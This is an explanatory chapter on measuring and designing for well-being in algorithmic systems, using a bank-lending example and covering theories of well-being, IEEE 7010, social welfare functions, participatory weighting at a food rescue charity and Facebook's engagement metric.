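A hiring process can meet every requirement on name-swap gaps and selection rates and still make women and men equally miserable. Fairness requirements compare how a system treats people, but IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* also calls for increased well-being. To test for an increase, a team has to decide what makes a person's life good and find out whether the system changed it.

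### One refusal, four theories

Suppose a bank refuses Marta, a café worker, a €10,000 loan to open a food stall because her score is only 0.5. The stall would have failed within a year, and she would have spent three more years paying off the debt. Instead, she is angry for a month and keeps her job. Whether the refusal was good for her depends on which theory of well-being is used. *Well-Being in Philosophy, Psychology and Economics* (Brey, 2012) sets out the main theories.

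Hedonists hold that only pleasure is good for a person in itself and only pain is bad. On this view, a month of anger is better than three years of worry, so the refusal was probably good for Marta. Jeremy Bentham counted only the amount of pleasure, while John Stuart Mill thought some pleasures were worth more than others, and the pleasure of running one's own business might be one of the more valuable ones. The best-known objection to hedonism comes from Robert Nozick, who imagined a machine that gives its user constant pleasure in a simulated world. He argued that many people would refuse to plug in for life because they want a real life.

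According to desire theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are fulfilled. If only present desires count, the refusal harmed Marta. If her considered wishes for her whole life take priority, and she most wants a secure home for her children, it helped her. A third version counts what she would want if she were fully informed. She might then drop the plan, or still prefer to have tried and failed. Economists like desire theories because people can rank their preferences, but the bank can't observe the preferences Marta would have if she were fully informed. Brey adds that even informed people can want things that seem bad for them.

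According to objective-list theories, certain goods improve a life whether or not the person wants them. James Griffin's list includes accomplishment, autonomy, understanding, enjoyment and deep personal relationships. The refusal deprived Marta of a chance of accomplishment but spared her a debt that might have strained her marriage, and the list doesn't show which matters more. Critics also find such lists paternalistic, and a bank that refused loans for the applicants' own good would be open to the same criticism.

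Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum focus on *capabilities*, which are people's real opportunities to do and be things they have reason to value. Brey classifies Nussbaum's version, which lists ten capabilities, as an objective-list theory. A loan is only a resource, and whether it gives Marta a real opportunity depends on things like her health, her skills and whether the town licenses food stalls. The refusal of the loan closed off one option, but defaulting on it might have closed off others, such as renting a flat.

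| If well-being consists of… | …the bank would have to find out |
|---|---|
| pleasure | how applicants feel over the following years, with and without the loan |
| fulfilled desires | what they want, and what they would want if they knew the outcome |
| objective goods | how their health, relationships and achievements change |
| capabilities | which options they gain and lose, including ones they don't use |

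Brey sees no resolution to this debate in sight. A design team can still make progress, because the theories often agree. For example, few people would say that a debt was good for a borrower who never wanted it, couldn't repay it and lost a home over it.

### Should designers aim at well-being itself?

In 2012 Van de Poel asked whether it is possible to design for well-being and identified two obstacles. First, designers have to know what makes users' lives good, predict how a product that doesn't exist yet will affect that, and translate the prediction into requirements. Second, they have to combine effects that may have no common scale, both within one person's life and across many people's lives.

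For people in great poverty, Van de Poel suggests setting a minimum for each basic capability and looking for a design that reaches them all. For better-off users, he suggests choosing a group who share a goal or a vision of the good life, and designing for the mix of values that supports it. For people who want to work for themselves, a bank could combine a small first loan, advice and the right to postpone a payment. Van de Poel doubts that designers have a duty to increase the well-being of anyone except users, but the duty not to harm others is harder to dismiss. The bank may have no duty to increase the well-being of a borrower's brother who guarantees the loan, but it shouldn't let him sign without understanding the risk.

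Aiming at narrower goods is easier, but designers can pick the wrong ones. Annemarie Mink redesigned a silk-reeling machine for an Indian development organisation. The new machine wasted less energy, was safer and caused the women who used it fewer physical problems. It was also light enough to use at home, as the brief required. Years later Mink asked the reason for this requirement, and learned that people in the villages, mainly men, disliked women working in reeling centres. The women themselves liked working there. Nussbaum's list of capabilities includes *affiliation*, being able to live with others and take part in social life, so checking the brief against the list might have led Mink to ask before she redesigned the machine.

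It seems that designers should build for narrow aspects of well-being but consider a wider list when choosing them. For example, a walking frame helps elderly people move around, which matters partly because they want to see friends. The frame should therefore have a seat comfortable enough for a chat in the street, which an engineer can test even though they can't test the friendship itself.

In *Positive Design*, Desmet and Pohlmeyer (2013) set a more ambitious aim. They want each design to include pleasure, personal significance and virtue, and to help people flourish. They point out that people who own plenty of phones, cars and dishwashers may still be unhappy, while others may be happy without them. The three ingredients are useful prompts for a bank's design team, but an auditor would struggle to decide whether a loan promotes virtue.

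In *Design for well-being*, Smits (2018) tries to draw practical guidance from the theories without choosing between them. Smits advises teams to anticipate how the technology will affect well-being, identify what well-being consists of, and assess both how people judge their lives and how they are actually doing.

### Asking people how their lives are going

Psychologists mostly study *subjective well-being*, which Ed Diener divided into pleasant feelings, unpleasant feelings and satisfaction with life. The OECD's 2013 guidelines for statistical offices recommend asking people how satisfied they are with their life as a whole, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely). The guidelines' other core questions cover whether the things people do are worthwhile, and how happy, worried and depressed they felt yesterday. Diener's Satisfaction With Life Scale has people rate five statements from 1 to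 7, for a total between 5 and 35.

These answers can differ. A new parent may be exhausted most of the day but very satisfied with life. Daniel Kahneman argued that people's summaries of their own happiness are unreliable, so researchers should study feelings as they occur, for example by prompting people at random moments. Diener replied that people who think they are happy generally are. The dispute resembles the one between hedonists and their critics, so researchers who choose a scale are also partly choosing a theory of well-being.

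Tyler VanderWeele's flourishing survey is broader, with two questions on each of six domains: happiness and life satisfaction, physical and mental health, purpose in life, character, relationships, and financial security. The first five are ends in themselves, while financial security is a means of sustaining them. A lender that asked only about financial security would not learn that a borrower was meeting every payment by working nights and never seeing their family.

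A scale is *reliable* if it gives similar results when nothing has changed. Alan Krueger and David Schkade asked 229 women about their life satisfaction twice, two weeks apart, and the two sets of answers had a correlation of about 0.6. If the standard deviation of the answers is 2 points, the change in one person's answer over a fortnight then has a standard deviation of

> 2 × √[2 × (1 − 0.6)] = 1.8 points

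If one borrower's answer to a well-being question drops by a point, the bank has learned very little. The average change among 1,000 borrowers is much more precise, with a standard error of about 0.06. But averaging doesn't remove bias, and borrowers may give more positive answers when the survey comes from their own bank.

Even serious events have only moderate effects on these scales. Unemployed people typically report life satisfaction between half a point and a point lower than similar people with jobs. People also adapt to some events more than others. Average satisfaction falls sharply after the death of a spouse and then largely recovers over several years, but it tends to stay low throughout unemployment. A survey soon after a loan decision could therefore overstate the decision's lasting effect.

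### IEEE 7010, step by step

IEEE published the first international standard on AI and well-being in May 2020. Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues, who helped write the standard, explain in *IEEE 7010* (2020) that it is a "recommended practice". A recommended practice is weaker than a full standard, which states what users must do, but stronger than a guide. IEEE's document groups its indicators into twelve domains, including affect, health, work, education, community, culture, government and the environment. Its definition of well-being covers communities and a thriving natural environment as well as individual lives, so a system could score well by reducing pollution without benefiting its users.

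The standard describes an assessment with five activities. The bank could carry them out like this:

1. The team writes down what the lending system does, what need it meets, who its users and other stakeholders are, and which good and bad effects are likely. It then interviews applicants, loan officers, guarantors and borrowers' families.
2. It builds a dashboard of indicators, preferably ones that researchers have already validated. For each, it records the source, the domain, the reason for choosing it and any changes. The bank might choose life satisfaction, worry about money and the share of borrowers in arrears.
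3. It plans how to collect the data, then takes a baseline from borrowers and from statistically similar people who don't use the system. It repeats the measurements over time.
4. It compares the results with the baseline and the other group, and uses them to improve the system.
5. It repeats the cycle, revising the indicators and the data plan as it learns more.

The comparison group is the most valuable part, because without one the bank couldn't separate its system's effects from those of an economic recovery. An auditor could check that the bank followed these steps. But as Schiff and colleagues describe it, the process sets no level of well-being that a system must reach, and it leaves most of the response to the organisation. They acknowledged that there were "not yet examples or case studies of its use" when the standard appeared. The standard's annexes illustrate the method with hypothetical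 organisations, which can clarify the steps but can't provide evidence that the method improved anyone's life.

### A return on flourishing

Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, go further and propose a formula for success. They describe each person's flourishing by six numbers, for physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. The person's flourishing, Fᵢ, is some function of these, and the total is a weighted sum:

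> F = ω₁F₁ + ω₂F₂ + … + ωₙFₙ

The weights, ω, can give more importance to people who are worse off. Ruan and colleagues then write F as a weighted sum of the six dimensions, using the same symbol for a different set of weights. Somebody therefore has to choose weights for people and weights for dimensions, and the paper leaves both to public or institutional decision. The *return on flourishing* is the change in F divided by the resources invested, C:

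> RoF = ΔF / C

Imagine that the bank spends €10 per borrower on automated daily reminders. More borrowers pay on time, but many find the messages stressful. These invented averages are on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Dimension | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Emotional | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| Financial | 5.5 | 6.1 |
| Relational | 7.2 | 7.1 |
| Spiritual | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Planetary | 6.0 | 6.0 |

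With equal weights, flourishing rises by 0.3 / 6 = 0.05 points, or 0.005 points per euro. If emotional well-being instead has a weight of one half and the other five dimensions one tenth each, flourishing falls by 0.05 points on the same data, which makes the project look harmful.

Ruan and colleagues anticipate this kind of problem and don't treat a positive return as enough. In their decision rule, an organisation should normally approve a system only if five conditions hold:

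- The return is positive compared with what would have happened without the system.
- No important dimension falls below a threshold agreed in advance.
- No substantially affected group suffers an unacceptable loss.
- The result holds up under other weights, measures, time horizons and assumptions about causes.
- The system does at least as well as feasible alternatives.

If the bank had agreed on a floor of 6.5 for emotional well-being, the reminders would fail, no matter how much borrowers' finances improved. They would also fail the fourth condition. The paper's own example is an imaginary service company whose AI tools raise output by 15% and cut errors by 12%, while workers lose autonomy, security and a sense of meaning. The company would have to redesign the work before extending it.

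The floors are the strongest part of the proposal, and they work without the ratio. The ratio has two weaknesses. It favours small, cheap projects, since spending €1 to gain 0.01 points gives twice the return of spending €20 to gain 0.1. It also compares flourishing before and after, although the decision rule requires a comparison with what would have happened without the system. A helpful system could therefore have a negative return in a recession.

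Ruan and colleagues suggest supplementing surveys, which are slow and costly, with data that organisations already hold, such as sickness absence and use of support services. They warn that such figures can be ambiguous. A rise in calls to a debt-advice line may mean that more borrowers are in trouble or that more of them know about the line.

The paper also includes a formula in which an AI system maximises a weighted sum of profit and flourishing. But it doesn't claim that the measure is ready to serve as a *reward function*, the quantity an AI system learns to maximise. Its authors haven't calibrated the weights or tested the framework in a field trial, and they describe the return as an aid to decisions with "explicit guardrails".

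### Finding the system's share

A borrower's satisfaction with life depends on health, family, work and many other things, so the effect of a lending system is hard to detect. If falling behind on a loan lowers life satisfaction by half a point, and a new repayment plan prevents this for one borrower in ten, the average improvement is 0.05 points.

To detect it, the bank could offer the plan to a random half of its borrowers and survey everyone a year later. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, it needs

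> people in each group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation)² / (difference)²

With a standard deviation of 2, this is 2 × 7.84 × 4 / 0.0025, or about 25,100 in each group. Halving the difference quadruples the number:

| True difference in points | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 250 |
| 0.25 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 6,300 |
| 0.05 | 25,100 |

The required sample size counts only people who answer, so if three in ten do, the bank has to invite about 84,000 people in each group. Borrowers in trouble may be the least likely to reply. Asking everyone the same question before the trial reduces the number of answers needed. If the earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.6, that number falls to about 16,100 in each group, though the correlation will probably be lower for answers a year apart.

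A change of 0.05 points in life satisfaction can matter if it affects enough people. The British Treasury's 2021 guidance on well-being defines a WELLBY as one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year. If 100,000 borrowers each gain 0.05 points for a year, the total gain is 5,000 WELLBYs. A system can therefore do a lot of good or harm that an ordinary survey would miss.

The bank can use a smaller sample if it studies the people the plan is most likely to affect. If it can identify a group in which half the borrowers would fall behind without the plan and none would with it, the average effect in that group is 0.25 points, and 1,000 people in each half of the sample are enough.

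A large sample doesn't correct for groups that differ from the start. Approved applicants would probably be more satisfied than refused ones even without the loan, because they tend to have better jobs. The bank's test loans avoid this problem because they went to 700 applicants chosen at random from the 7,000 below the threshold. Comparing these borrowers with the 6,300 refused applicants would probably detect an average effect on satisfaction if it were 0.22 points or more. But only half of the test borrowers repaid. If a loan raised satisfaction by 0.4 points for them and lowered it by 0.4 for the rest, the average effect would be zero. The comparison also measures the effect of this bank's loan, not of borrowing in general, because some refused applicants will have borrowed elsewhere.

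### Well-being requirements that can be checked

| Requirement | Can an auditor check it? |
|---|---|
| The system shall increase well-being | No, without a theory, a scale, a population and a comparison |
| The bank shall follow the five activities of IEEE 7010 | Yes, from documents, but the result may be poor |
| The new plan shall raise average life satisfaction by 0.05 points | Only with a very large randomised trial |
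| The new plan shall not lower average life satisfaction by 0.25 points or more | Yes, with a randomised trial of ordinary size |
| At most 10% of approved borrowers shall fall more than ninety days behind | Yes, from the bank's records |
| Any borrower who asks shall be able to postpone one payment a year | Yes, by asking |

The last requirement concerns a capability, so the bank can meet it even if nobody postpones a payment. Very low use would still be worth investigating, because borrowers may not need the option, may not know about it, or may fear that using it will hurt their credit record.

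For most systems, it makes sense to set limits on specific harms, guarantee specific options and use a survey to catch serious damage that the other requirements miss. For the repayment plan, the bank could write:

> The bank shall offer the plan to a random half of eligible borrowers and survey both halves after twelve months, with at least 1,500 responses from each. The 95% interval for the difference in average life satisfaction shall exclude a fall of 0.25 points or more. The share of borrowers more than ninety days behind on payments shall be at least 2 percentage points lower among those offered the plan than among the others.

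A plan with no effect on life satisfaction would pass the survey part about 93% of the time, and one that lowered it by 0.25 points would pass 2.5% of the time. The bank would still have to report response rates, because the result could mislead if unhappy borrowers in one half stopped answering.

If well-being consists of getting what one wants, the bank needs another measure. It could ask refused applicants such as Marta a year later whether, knowing what they know now, they would still have wanted the loan. An auditor could easily check the percentage who say yes. But Marta won't know that her stall would have failed, and people sometimes stop wanting what they couldn't get, so a low percentage wouldn't prove that the refusals were good for them.

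## Weighing the interests of different stakeholders

A bank that can measure well-being still has to decide whose to measure, and what to do when one person's gain is another's loss. Suppose it asks some borrowers to find a guarantor, who must pay if they don't. Under a full guarantee, the guarantor backs the whole loan. Under a half guarantee, the borrower gets a smaller loan and the guarantor backs half of it. With no guarantee, the loan is smaller still, and the loan officer has more checks to do. These invented figures give each person's well-being on a scale from 0 to 10:

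| Policy | Borrower | Guarantor | Loan officer | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full guarantee | 10 | 2 | 6 | 18 | 120 | 2 |
| Half guarantee | 7 | 4 | 6 | 17 | 168 | 4 |
| No guarantee | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 125 | 5 |

"The bank shall promote the well-being of all stakeholders" doesn't determine which policy to choose. To choose, the bank needs a *social welfare function*, a rule that combines several people's well-being into one ranking of the options. The last three columns show three such rules, and each ranks a different policy first.

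The sum, which utilitarians use, gives a point the same weight whoever gets it. The product comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining and gives equal weight to proportional changes, so doubling the guarantor's well-being from 2 to 4 would make up for halving the borrower's from 10 to 5. Ranking by the lowest score puts the worst-off person first, however much the others lose. Economists name this rule after John Rawls, although he meant his principle for a society's basic institutions rather than for loan policies.

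Giving *priority* to the worse off is a compromise, in which everyone's gains count but a point matters more to someone who has few. A common formula for n people with well-being u₁ to uₙ is:

> W = (u₁^(1 − e) + u₂^(1 − e) + … + uₙ^(1 − e)) / (1 − e)

The number e, which the bank's data do not determine, sets the strength of the priority. At e = 0 the formula is the sum. Near e = 1 it ranks options as the product does, and for very large e it ranks them by the lowest score. In the example, the full guarantee is best up to about e = 0.4, the half guarantee is best from there to about e = 4.4, and having no guarantee is best above that.

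Which stakeholders are counted can matter more than the formula used to combine their scores. If the bank leaves out the guarantor, who never uses its system, the full guarantee has the highest sum and product of scores and ties for the highest minimum score. In *The Role of Engineers in Harmonising Human Values for AI Systems Design*, Umbrello (2022) counts even the environment and nonhuman animals as possible indirect stakeholders. Since they can't answer a survey, someone else would have to supply their scores.

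### Rankings and comparisons

The bank could avoid scores and ask each person only to rank the policies. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining rankings is fully satisfactory when there are at least three options. Arrow wanted a method that turns any set of individual rankings into one consistent group ranking and meets three conditions:

1. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranks it higher.
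2. The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
3. No single person's preferences always prevail.

No method can do all this. Majority voting, for example, fails to produce a consistent ranking if Ana ranks three options X, Y, Z, Ben ranks them Y, Z, X, and Cem ranks them Z, X, Y. A majority of two then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

Rankings also leave out how much people gain or lose. The guarantor would rank the policies the same way if his scores were 4.8, 4.9 and 5, but his objection to the full guarantee would then be much weaker.

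Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility result still holds when we know how strongly each person feels, if we can't compare one person's well-being with another's. If we can compare gains between people, ranking options by the sum of people's well-being scores meets Arrow's conditions (restated for scores). If we can compare levels of well-being, ranking them by the lowest score does too.

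All three rules rely on scores that people can dispute. Suppose the bank decides that the guarantor is a reserved man who uses only the bottom half of the scale, and doubles his scores. The half guarantee is then best by all three rules, but there is no agreed test of whether the correction is right. The product has the advantage that doubling one person's scores doesn't change its ranking, but the ranking does depend on where each person's zero lies. If the bank instead adds 3 points to each of the guarantor's original scores, the full guarantee has the highest product, at 300 against 294. Nash set the zero at what each party would get if they failed to agree, which favours people who would lose little by walking away.

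### When a stricter fairness rule hurts everyone

Fairness criteria still involve comparing stakeholders' interests. Hu and Chen (2019) prove in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* that, given suitable weights, a planner maximising the weighted sum of people's well-being would make the same decisions as any error-minimising model. In their calculation, a person's weight is inversely proportional to what they gain from a favourable decision. If a loan would help Marta twice as much as another applicant and the bank treats the two as equals, it implicitly gives her well-being half the weight. But many sets of weights fit the same yes-or-no decisions, so an auditor can't deduce the bank's values from its approvals.

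Hu and Chen prove that tightening a fairness constraint can leave both groups with fewer approvals while also worsening the model's own objective. They measured a group's welfare by the share of its members who get a favourable decision. Their main result is for a support vector machine, a type of model that draws a boundary between approvals and refusals, with a limit on how strongly group membership can vary with people's distance from that boundary. Tightening the limit moves the boundary, and people close to it can change sides in either direction. On the Adult income data, the welfare of women and men rose and fell irregularly as the limit tightened, and some stricter settings were worse for both than a looser one.

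This is more extreme than levelling down, in which only the better-served group has to lose. It violates the *Pareto principle*, that if everyone prefers one option to another, we should prefer it too. But the theorem shows only that this can happen. Hu and Chen also count every approval as a benefit, but a loan can ruin the borrower.

*Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) proposes fairness criteria that take such harm into account. A team has to decide how much each combination of decision and outcome helps or harms a person, which groups to compare, which people within them have an equal claim to the benefit, and what pattern the benefits should follow. Ordinary fairness criteria are special cases of this approach. Equal true positive rates, for instance, result from counting an approval as one unit of benefit, recognising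 only the claims of people who would repay, and requiring equal average benefits across groups.

To apply this to the lending system, suppose a loan is worth 1 to a borrower who repays and −2 to one who defaults, a refusal is worth 0, and every applicant has an equal claim. The average benefits per applicant are:

| System | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approve scores of 0.5 and above | 0.32 | 0.08 |
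| Also approve everyone in B who scores 0.3, for equal selection rates | 0.32 | −0.05 |
| Approve only scores of 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.175 |
| Approve all of B but only half of A at a score of 0.9 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

Equalising selection rates by lending more to B makes B worse off than having no loans at all. Raising the threshold to 0.9 helps both groups, because the loans it prevents do more harm than good on average. Baumann and colleagues give formulas for four patterns, and these systems satisfy them differently:

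- Equality requires the same average benefit in both groups, so only the last system passes. *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) also proposes equalising welfare.
- *Maximin* requires the highest possible benefit for the worse-off group. The last two systems both achieve this.
- Priority gives the worse-off group's benefit extra weight in a sum, which favours approving all scores of 0.9.
- *Sufficiency* in this sense (unlike the statistical criterion of the same name) requires a minimum for each group. With a minimum of 0.1, the last two systems pass.

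This result depends heavily on the value of −2 assigned to a default for the borrower. If that value is −0.5 instead, B's average benefit is 0.26 with a threshold of 0.5 and 0.21 with a threshold of 0.9, so maximin favours the lower threshold. Baumann's 2025 thesis, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, also identifies cases in which constraints meant to improve fairness leave some subgroups significantly worse off.

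Welfare should not replace fairness. Suppose the bank refuses 50 creditworthy members of B because of their surnames, and lowers fees for everyone else in B enough to raise the group's average benefit. This could be an improvement under all the group formulas above, but the bank has wronged those 50 people, and other customers' lower fees don't make up for it. Hu and Chen describe utility as a partial perspective and accept that it leaves out some reasons to limit inequality. The bank could therefore use a welfare function to choose among policies that already meet its fairness requirements, and reconsider a requirement if meeting it makes every group worse off.

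### Letting stakeholders set the weights

If no formula supplies its own weights, perhaps the people affected should choose them. The best-documented attempt to let them do so took place at 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Staff matched donations with recipients by hand, often choosing whatever was convenient, and a fifth of the organisations received 70% of the donations. Choosing the nearest recipient saves volunteers time but favours wealthier areas, where many donors are.

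Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, describe how they spent a year designing a matching algorithm with 23 participants from the charity's staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors. It works like this:

1. Interviews with stakeholders suggested the factors to consider, such as travel time, local poverty and the time since an organisation's last donation.
2. Each participant chose between two imaginary recipients 40 to 50 times, and the researchers fitted a scoring formula to the choices. Fifteen participants also wrote a scoring rule of their own and then picked whichever version represented them better. Ten preferred the fitted formula.
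3. For each donation, every participant's formula ranks all the possible recipients. The system combines the rankings with the *Borda rule*, which gives an option more points the higher it ranks.
4. A dispatcher sees the top twelve recipients, with an explanation of how each group ranked them, and makes the decision.

By Arrow's theorem, the Borda rule has to break one of the conditions, and it breaks independence of irrelevant alternatives. If one voter ranks three recipients a, b, c and another ranks them b, c, a, then b beats a by 3 points to 2. If the second voter moves a above c, a and b tie at 3 points, although neither voter has changed the order in which they rank a and b.

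In *WeBuildAI*, participants also decided how much each group's vote should count. On average, they gave 46% of the voting power to staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Only three staff members took part, so each had about five times the voting power of a single recipient organisation. Most participants thought staff deserved the largest share because they knew the whole operation.

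The researchers tested the algorithm on records of 1,760 past donations:

| | Staff's actual choices | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality of donations between recipients (Gini index, 0 to 100) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of recipients with the fewest | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in recipients' areas | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

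The algorithm did better on every row, but this was a simulation, so it doesn't show whether volunteers would have accepted the trips or dispatchers followed the advice. Picking recipients at random would have produced an even lower Gini index, of 32, but it would not have directed food to poorer areas as the algorithm did.

Lee and colleagues explain that the people who eat the food had no vote because they generally knew nothing about how the deliveries worked and the charity had no contact details for them. Staff at the recipient organisations represented their interests instead. All but one of the participants were white, and their average household income was $65,700. Letting participants set the weights therefore made the earlier decision about whom to invite the most important one.

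*Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) built on the project by using models of 18 of its stakeholders to test whether a computer can infer a social welfare function from examples of the function's outputs. This could help reveal the weights behind a policymaker's past choices. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *Current Projects*, the team now works with an international food rescue organisation on using the method more widely.

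A simpler way to combine stakeholders' views is to average their weights, but this can leave a minority with no influence on the decisions. Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, use an extreme case in which two groups want opposite things. Suppose 60% of stakeholders want food to go to the larger of any two organisations, 40% want it to go to the smaller, and neither group cares about anything else. The average slightly favours larger organisations, so the system always ranks the larger one higher.

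Baharav and colleagues instead treat each person's weights as a direction and choose the compromise direction that minimises the average squared angle to everyone's. In this case the compromise lies 72 degrees from the majority's direction and 108 from the minority's. If the recipients' features vary equally in all directions, the resulting rankings agree with the majority on 60% of pairs and with the minority on 40%. The researchers prove that, under the same assumption, their rule generally gives every group at least its proportional share. In this example, though, it does so by ranking recipients mostly on some other factor that nobody asked for, and taking turns would be easier to explain.

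### Vetoes and deliberation

Another method from value sensitive design avoids weights. Designers should usually include features that most stakeholders want, called *value flows*, and should avoid features that some stakeholders strongly oppose, called *value dams*. If the bank treats a score of 2 as strong opposition, the guarantor's score rules out the full guarantee, and the half guarantee then has the highest sum. Dams protect a minority with a serious objection, but a team has to decide how many objectors are enough to create one. Dams can also protect privilege, because a bank's shareholders may strongly oppose anything that lowers profits.

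Stakeholders could also negotiate, but Van de Poel warns that a compromise may reflect the views of the most powerful and neglect marginalised people and future generations. He discusses deliberation aimed at what Rawls called an *overlapping consensus*, in which people agree on a requirement for different reasons. For example, a guarantor who fears for his savings and a loan officer who dreads chasing relatives for money could both support a cap on loan guarantees without agreeing on which value matters more.

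A decision process can combine deliberation with formulas. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a funding process in which citizens set some of the allocation rule's parameters before the rule ran. Each participant then received a receipt showing how the process had spent their share of a virtual budget.

### Do people agree, and do they stick to their answers?

The food rescue participants all favoured poorer areas and places with less access to food, and every group's average formula had distance among its top three factors. They disagreed about whether to favour large or small organisations and how much weight to give each factor, with staff giving much more to travel time and recent donations. Baharav and colleagues compared five ways of combining people's views on three real data sets, including this one. Views were similar enough that all five gave every group its proportional share.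 The methods produced clearly different results only after the researchers selected participants who disagreed more. This is encouraging for projects like the charity's, but its participants had all volunteered to help the same organisation, and other stakeholders, such as a bank's borrowers and shareholders, may have less in common.

People's answers also vary over time. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of two studies, which recruited 82 people, participants gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time when nearly everyone agreed on the case. For controversial cases this fell to between 86% and 88%. Some of this variation may cancel out when a system combines many people's answers,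 though the researchers didn't test this. But designers most need guidance on the controversial cases, and most surveys ask only once.

*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports on 20 interviews about allocating kidneys. Four people changed their opinions as they talked, which can be an improvement, and six expressed uncertainty about their judgements. Ten used cut-offs or other rules that a simple weighted sum can't capture. Thirteen thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted it used cautiously, with substantial human oversight.

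The way researchers ask people about their priorities also affects the answers. One of the charity's employees focused on travel time when comparing pairs of recipients, but on poverty and income when writing a scoring rule. She chose the formula based on her comparisons because it fitted daily practice, while the rule expressed her ideals. It isn't obvious whether an algorithm should follow people's practice or their ideals.

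### The power to say no

Participants in the food project influenced the ranking, but the charity had already decided it wanted an algorithm. Most participants trusted the result more because they had helped build it. One volunteer, however, trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food. Her loss of trust seems reasonable, so a rise in trust is a poor measure of whether participation worked.

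Amsterdam's council of welfare recipients advised the city to stop its screening model, but the city continued. Opponents in Boston had more success against an algorithm for setting school start times that was meant to reduce racial disparities. According to Lee and colleagues, its designers had overlooked important values and constraints of the people affected, and the city dropped it after a public backlash. Consulting those people earlier might have prevented the backlash.

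More recent work suggests that such power is still uncommon. *Designing for Proactive Accountability* (Katzman, Green and Dillahunt, 2026), a study of Detroit's food sovereignty movement, finds that marginalised communities often have little power to address a technology's harms until after they occur. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) presents a way to build AI from parts that different stakeholders contribute, but the researchers assembled and ran the systems themselves and acknowledge that this isn't collective governance. People may also stop taking part if they are consulted but have no influence, according to *The Right to AI* (2025).

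A requirement can give stakeholders some of this power in advance:

> Before changing its guarantee policy, the bank shall ask at least 100 borrowers, 100 guarantors and 30 loan officers to score each option from 0 to 10, twice, four weeks apart. It shall publish the average scores and the weight it gives each group. If more than a quarter of any group scores an option 2 or lower both times, the bank shall not adopt that option without the consent of a panel elected by that group.

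An auditor could check all of this from the bank's records, and the full guarantee would probably fail. The panel could block a policy but couldn't make the bank propose a better one. The borrowers' children would live with the consequences of a default but have no vote, so the bank would have to decide who speaks for them.

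## What happened when systems were optimised for well-being

A social media company can't consult a panel about each of the billions of choices its software makes about what people see, as a bank can before changing its guarantee policy, so it gives the software a number to maximise. Some companies have looked for a number that represents users' well-being, and researchers have tested similar ideas on thousands of people at a time. Most of the evidence therefore comes from feeds and chatbots rather than loans or benefits.

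### How a measure parts from its goal

Well-being is slow and expensive to measure, so companies choose a proxy they can record immediately, such as comments or thumbs-up ratings. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it to control something. This is known as *Goodhart's law*, and its usual, simpler form is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

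Suppose 100 posts are available for a user's feed. The numbers are invented, and value to the reader runs from −5 to 5.

| Kind of post | Number of posts | Comments on each | Value to the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links to articles | 50 | 1 | 0 |
| Friends' everyday news | 30 | 5 | 2 |
| Friends' big news, such as a wedding | 18 | 10 | 4 |
| Quarrels | 2 | 20 | −3 |

Comments and value have a correlation of 0.56, so comments look like a reasonable proxy. The company now shows only the posts with the most comments:

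| Posts shown | Average comments | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| Top 50 | 7.4 | 2.5 |
| Top 20 | 11 | 3.3 |
| Top 5 | 14 | 1.2 |
| Top 2 | 20 | −3 |

The two measures rise together until the company pushes too hard. If it tested only the change from 100 posts to 20, it would conclude that comments measure value well.

People also respond to the ranking. If publishers notice what gets shown and replace 18 of the links with quarrels, the top 20 posts are all quarrels and their average value falls from 3.3 to −3, even though the company hasn't changed its formula. This proxy works until somebody maximises it, unlike the hospital score that used spending as a proxy for health, which was biased from the start.

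### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg changed the goal of Facebook's product teams from focusing on relevant content to helping people have "more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). Hagey and Horwitz (2021) describe what followed in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, using internal documents obtained by the Wall Street Journal. Zuckerberg said the aim was to strengthen bonds between users and improve their well-being, since research suggested that passively watching videos was worse for people than interacting with others. He expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook. The documents also show a commercial motive, because comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017.

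Facebook scored posts with a points system. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment, message or reshare 30. Multipliers depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. According to Nieman Lab (2021), reactions were worth more than likes because they suggested a greater emotional impact. According to an internal note quoted by CNN Business, the team built the first version in just over a month, though a spokeswoman said a lot of research lay behind it.

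The points did not depend on whether a comment was friendly. A BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" attracted 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If all of those comments counted as significant, they earned the same number of points as 480,000 likes, before any multipliers.

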